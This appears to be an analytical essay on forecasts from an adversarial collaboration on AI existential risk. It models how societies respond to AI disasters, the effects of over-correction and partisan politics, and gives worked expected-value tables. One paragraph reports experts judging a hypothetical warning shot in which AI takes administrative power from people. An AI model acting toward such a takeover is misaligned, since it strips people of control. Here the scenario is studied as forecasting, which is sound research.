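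The two groups could even agree about how well society would respond. Suppose, for illustration, that both expect the response to halve whatever danger remains. If the disasters alone would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.10 to 2.6 percent, the response would bring it down to 1.3 percent. If they would raise the concerned group's estimate from 25 to 34 percent, the response would bring it down to 17 percent. The starting and final figures are the medians the groups gave, but nobody in the project broke down an answer this way. Frightening news can raise a sceptic's estimate by a much larger factor, since an estimate of 0.10 percent can rise 26-fold but one of 25 percent can at most quadruple.

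This doesn't mean the concerned group thinks a disaster would make the world safer. Most participants seem to have imagined a world in which the disasters had happened and then judged that world as a whole, including what else must be true there. If AI causes two visible disasters by 2030 and people survive both, it may be because dangerous AI turned out to be clumsy, which would be reassuring even if governments did nothing.

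A separate exercise by the institute produced less encouraging results. Between four and six experts considered a warning shot in which AI took administrative power away from people, and they did not expect the danger to be lower afterwards. The institute suggested that such an event might not provoke a useful reaction, or might be unusually hard to recover from, but it warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few answers.

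### Laws and parties in the forecasts

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, one of the main disagreements between the sceptics and the concerned group was how well society would respond to dangers from AI. One sceptic thought people had a much stronger collective instinct for self-preservation than the concerned group believed.

Some concerned participants moved towards this view during the project. Six of the eleven lowered their estimates of existential risk, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. One went from 60 to 30 percent, partly for this reason. Another now thought it fairly likely that at least the European Union and the United States would pass rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. The European Union has since adopted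 an AI law, but Congress has not passed one for advanced models. These participants may have mistaken a burst of attention for a lasting correction.

They also expected some remedies to work much better than others. The researchers asked about twelve policies that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, had suggested for the United States. The concerned group put existential risk at 18 percent if the government carried out at least five of them by the end of 2030, and at 28 percent if it didn't. Their estimate fell to 9 percent if there were an enforced six-month international pause, but they gave such a pause only a 5 percent chance of happening. A federal rule that only required developers to test AI systems before release did not change the median estimate. A legislature that responds to a disaster by requiring tests might therefore satisfy voters but leave these experts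 as worried as before.

Participants also estimated the chance that AI would be politicised by 2030, meaning that the share of supporters who call it a top priority for the president and Congress would be at least twice as large in one party as in the other. Both groups of participants put the chance at 20 percent. The environment met this threshold in 2020, when 85 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans called it a top priority.

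At least half of the people in each group said the answer would not change their estimate of existential risk at all. This is weak evidence against the politicisation view, because participants spent at most ten minutes on the question and it measures a gap in attention, which is only loosely related to whether people take their position from their party. If 8 percent of Democrats and 4 percent of Republicans called AI a top priority, the gap would qualify, but 60 percent and 40 percent would not. Some participants may also have thought that politicisation could either help or hurt, with the two possibilities roughly cancelling out.

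### A worked example

The project's forecasts cover existential risk, not how likely society is to learn from a disaster, so the numbers in the following example are illustrative. In it, s is the chance that society survives the first AI disaster still able to respond, and c is the chance that, if it does, a lasting correction follows. Recognition, remedy and durability are all part of c.

Let the future be worth 1 if society corrects course, 0.4 if it survives but does not correct course, and 0 if it does not survive. The expected value of the future is then

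V = s × (c + 0.4 × (1 − c))

If s is 0.9 and c is 0.7, V is 0.738. Suppose that AI becomes a partisan issue and c depends on which party governs when the disaster happens, with each party equally likely to be in office. The table shows two versions of this case, followed by one in which the first disaster is much harder to survive.

| Situation | s | c | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is not a party issue | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.738 |
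| One party would probably correct course and the other probably wouldn't | 0.9 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.792 or 0.468, on average 0.63 |
| One party is better than before and the other worse by the same amount | 0.9 | 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.846 or 0.63, on average 0.738 |
| Survival is much less likely | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.41 |
| Survival is much less likely, and politicisation lowers c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

In the second row, politicisation reduces the expected value by 0.108. In the third, it leaves the expected value unchanged but makes the outcome less certain, because the result will be either clearly better or clearly worse than that value. Someone who cares only about the expected value has no reason to mind this uncertainty, but does have a new reason to care about elections. A 10-point rise in the chance that the better party governs would now add about 0.02 to V, whereas it added nothing when both parties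 would have responded alike.

Politicisation does less damage in absolute terms if the first disaster is hard to survive. A fall in c from 0.7 to 0.5 causes a loss of 0.06 when s is 0.5, compared with 0.108 when s is 0.9. The proportion lost is about 15 percent in both cases, but the best way to make up for it differs. Raising s from 0.5 to about 0.59 would fully offset the loss. If s is already 0.9, even certain survival would not be enough, and repairing the damage would require work on the politics.

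The forecasters' answers give a rough idea of which values of s each group might accept. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32 percent in the concerned group and 1 percent among the sceptics. If every existential catastrophe involved deaths on this scale, dividing each group's final estimate of existential risk by these figures would imply that humanity escapes permanent ruin after such a disaster about 88 percent of the time according to the sceptics, but only about 38 percent of the time according to the concerned group. These are ratios of medians and therefore weak evidence. They also describe the very worst disasters, and both groups would presumably think escape more likely after a smaller first one. But escaping permanent ruin is a much lower standard than having courts and legislatures that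 still work.

The value of 0.4 for an uncorrected future matters as much as anything else in the example. Suppose s is 0.9 and c falls from 0.7 to 0.5. If society could do fairly well without correcting course, and an uncorrected future was worth 0.8, the fall would lower the expected value by only 0.036. If that future was worth 0.1, the fall would lower it by 0.162. People who agree about American politics can therefore disagree about how much politicisation matters, because they disagree about how dangerous it is to go on as before.

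### More than one disaster

One way to avoid guessing that value is to suppose that every failure to correct course leads to another disaster, with the same s and c. An uncorrected future is then worth exactly what society had before the previous disaster, which is V, so

V = s × (c + (1 − c) × V)

V = s × c / (1 − s × (1 − c))

With s at 0.9 and c at 0.7, V rises to 0.863 because society gets another chance after each failure, as long as it survives.

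Politics can now affect the average V, which it could not do with a single disaster. Suppose again that c is either 0.9 or 0.5, depending on which party is in office. If chance decides the party separately at each disaster, V is still 0.863. If c keeps the same value throughout, V is either 0.890 or 0.818, and the average is slightly lower, at 0.854. When c is either 0.8 or 0.2, the average is 0.818 if chance decides each time and 0.760 if c keeps the same value.

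A country that keeps failing has to survive one disaster after another, and the harm from extra failures in the bad case outweighs the benefit of quicker success in the good case. Politicisation is therefore most dangerous when the same side wins every argument about AI for decades. Regular changes of power would reduce this danger, unless each new government repealed what the last one had done, which would lower c under both parties.

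### The cost of going too far

So far the example has treated every correction as a complete success. Write h for the share of the corrected future's value that society can expect to lose through over-correction, for example because a badly aimed rule delays medicines or keeps useful systems off the market. For a single disaster, the formula becomes

V = s × (c × (1 − h) + 0.4 × (1 − c))

With s at 0.9, c at 0.7 and h at 5 percent, V falls from 0.738 to about 0.71. If one party makes AI safety its own cause and its eagerness to act raises c to 0.9, V rises to about 0.81, provided h stays at 5 percent. But a party that wants to look tough may also write harsher rules than the danger justifies. Once h passes about 17 percent, the added harm outweighs the benefit of a greater chance of correction, and at 25 percent V is down to 0.64.

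In these terms, Matthew Barnett's later position is that c is already high and that more campaigning would mostly raise h. Ryan Greenblatt would start from a lower c and worry much less about h. They disagree partly about whether the next law would change c or h.

If h were above 60 percent, society would do better not to correct course at all. A permanent refusal to build advanced AI, which Nick Bostrom called unlikely but tragic, might do that much harm if the technology would otherwise have brought enormous benefits. The sceptics in the institute's project gave a 20 percent chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI without deploying it widely, whether because of a joint decision, high costs or something else. The concerned group gave it 4 percent. Neither figure estimates over-correction, since holding back might be wise or just cheaper.

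A single formula for both kinds of loss also obscures the fact that extinction, unlike an excessive rule, cannot be reversed. That is a reason to accept some risk of over-correction, though the decades of reduced reactor construction after Chernobyl suggest that reversing an over-correction may take a long time.

### How politicisation could help and how it could hurt

Party conflict could raise c by making AI a political priority. Many American voters fear AI, but few treat it as a top issue, and a party that talks about AI at every election can change that.

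It can also reward prevention, which voters seldom notice. A party can remind them that it passed a safety rule the other side tried to stop. Politicians who expect such a reward have a reason to act before a disaster as well as after one, which could raise s too.

The most lasting benefit may be a party committed to acting. It can keep experts on its staff and have a bill ready years before anyone needs it. When the public loses interest after a disaster, the party still has a reason to defend the law against industry lobbyists, because its reputation depends on the law. A reform that nobody opposed at the time may have no such defender.

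The most obvious harm is reversal, since each party has reason to undo a law associated with the other. Frequent reversals would also make a country's promises less believable abroad. In a race like the one Tan models, a rival has little reason to trust a restraint that may end at the next election.

The even odds in the worked example look too high, because opponents of a new federal law can create deadlock by stopping it at only one stage. Suppose that c is 0.8 when the committed party has enough power to legislate and 0.2 when it does not. The party would need that power five times out of six for c to average 0.7, the value the example assumes without politicisation. If it had that power one time in three, V would be about 0.58.

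Partisanship may also do harm by leading voters to reject a correct account of a disaster because they think the investigators belong to the other side. Their party may then make the problem worse, as people who favour gun control think Republican legislatures did when they loosened gun laws after mass shootings.

Whether the benefits of politicisation outweigh the harms depends a good deal on what would have happened without party conflict. If c is already 0.7, it has more room to fall than to rise. But suppose that Congress, left to its committees and lobbyists, would correct course only 20 percent of the time, and that with politicisation it would do so 60 percent of the time under one party and 10 percent under the other. If each party is equally likely to be in power, c rises on average from 0.2 to 0.35, and V rises from 0.468 to 0.549. Politicisation should therefore most worry people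 who trust society to learn from a disaster, though it may be welcome to those who expect Congress to do nothing without it.
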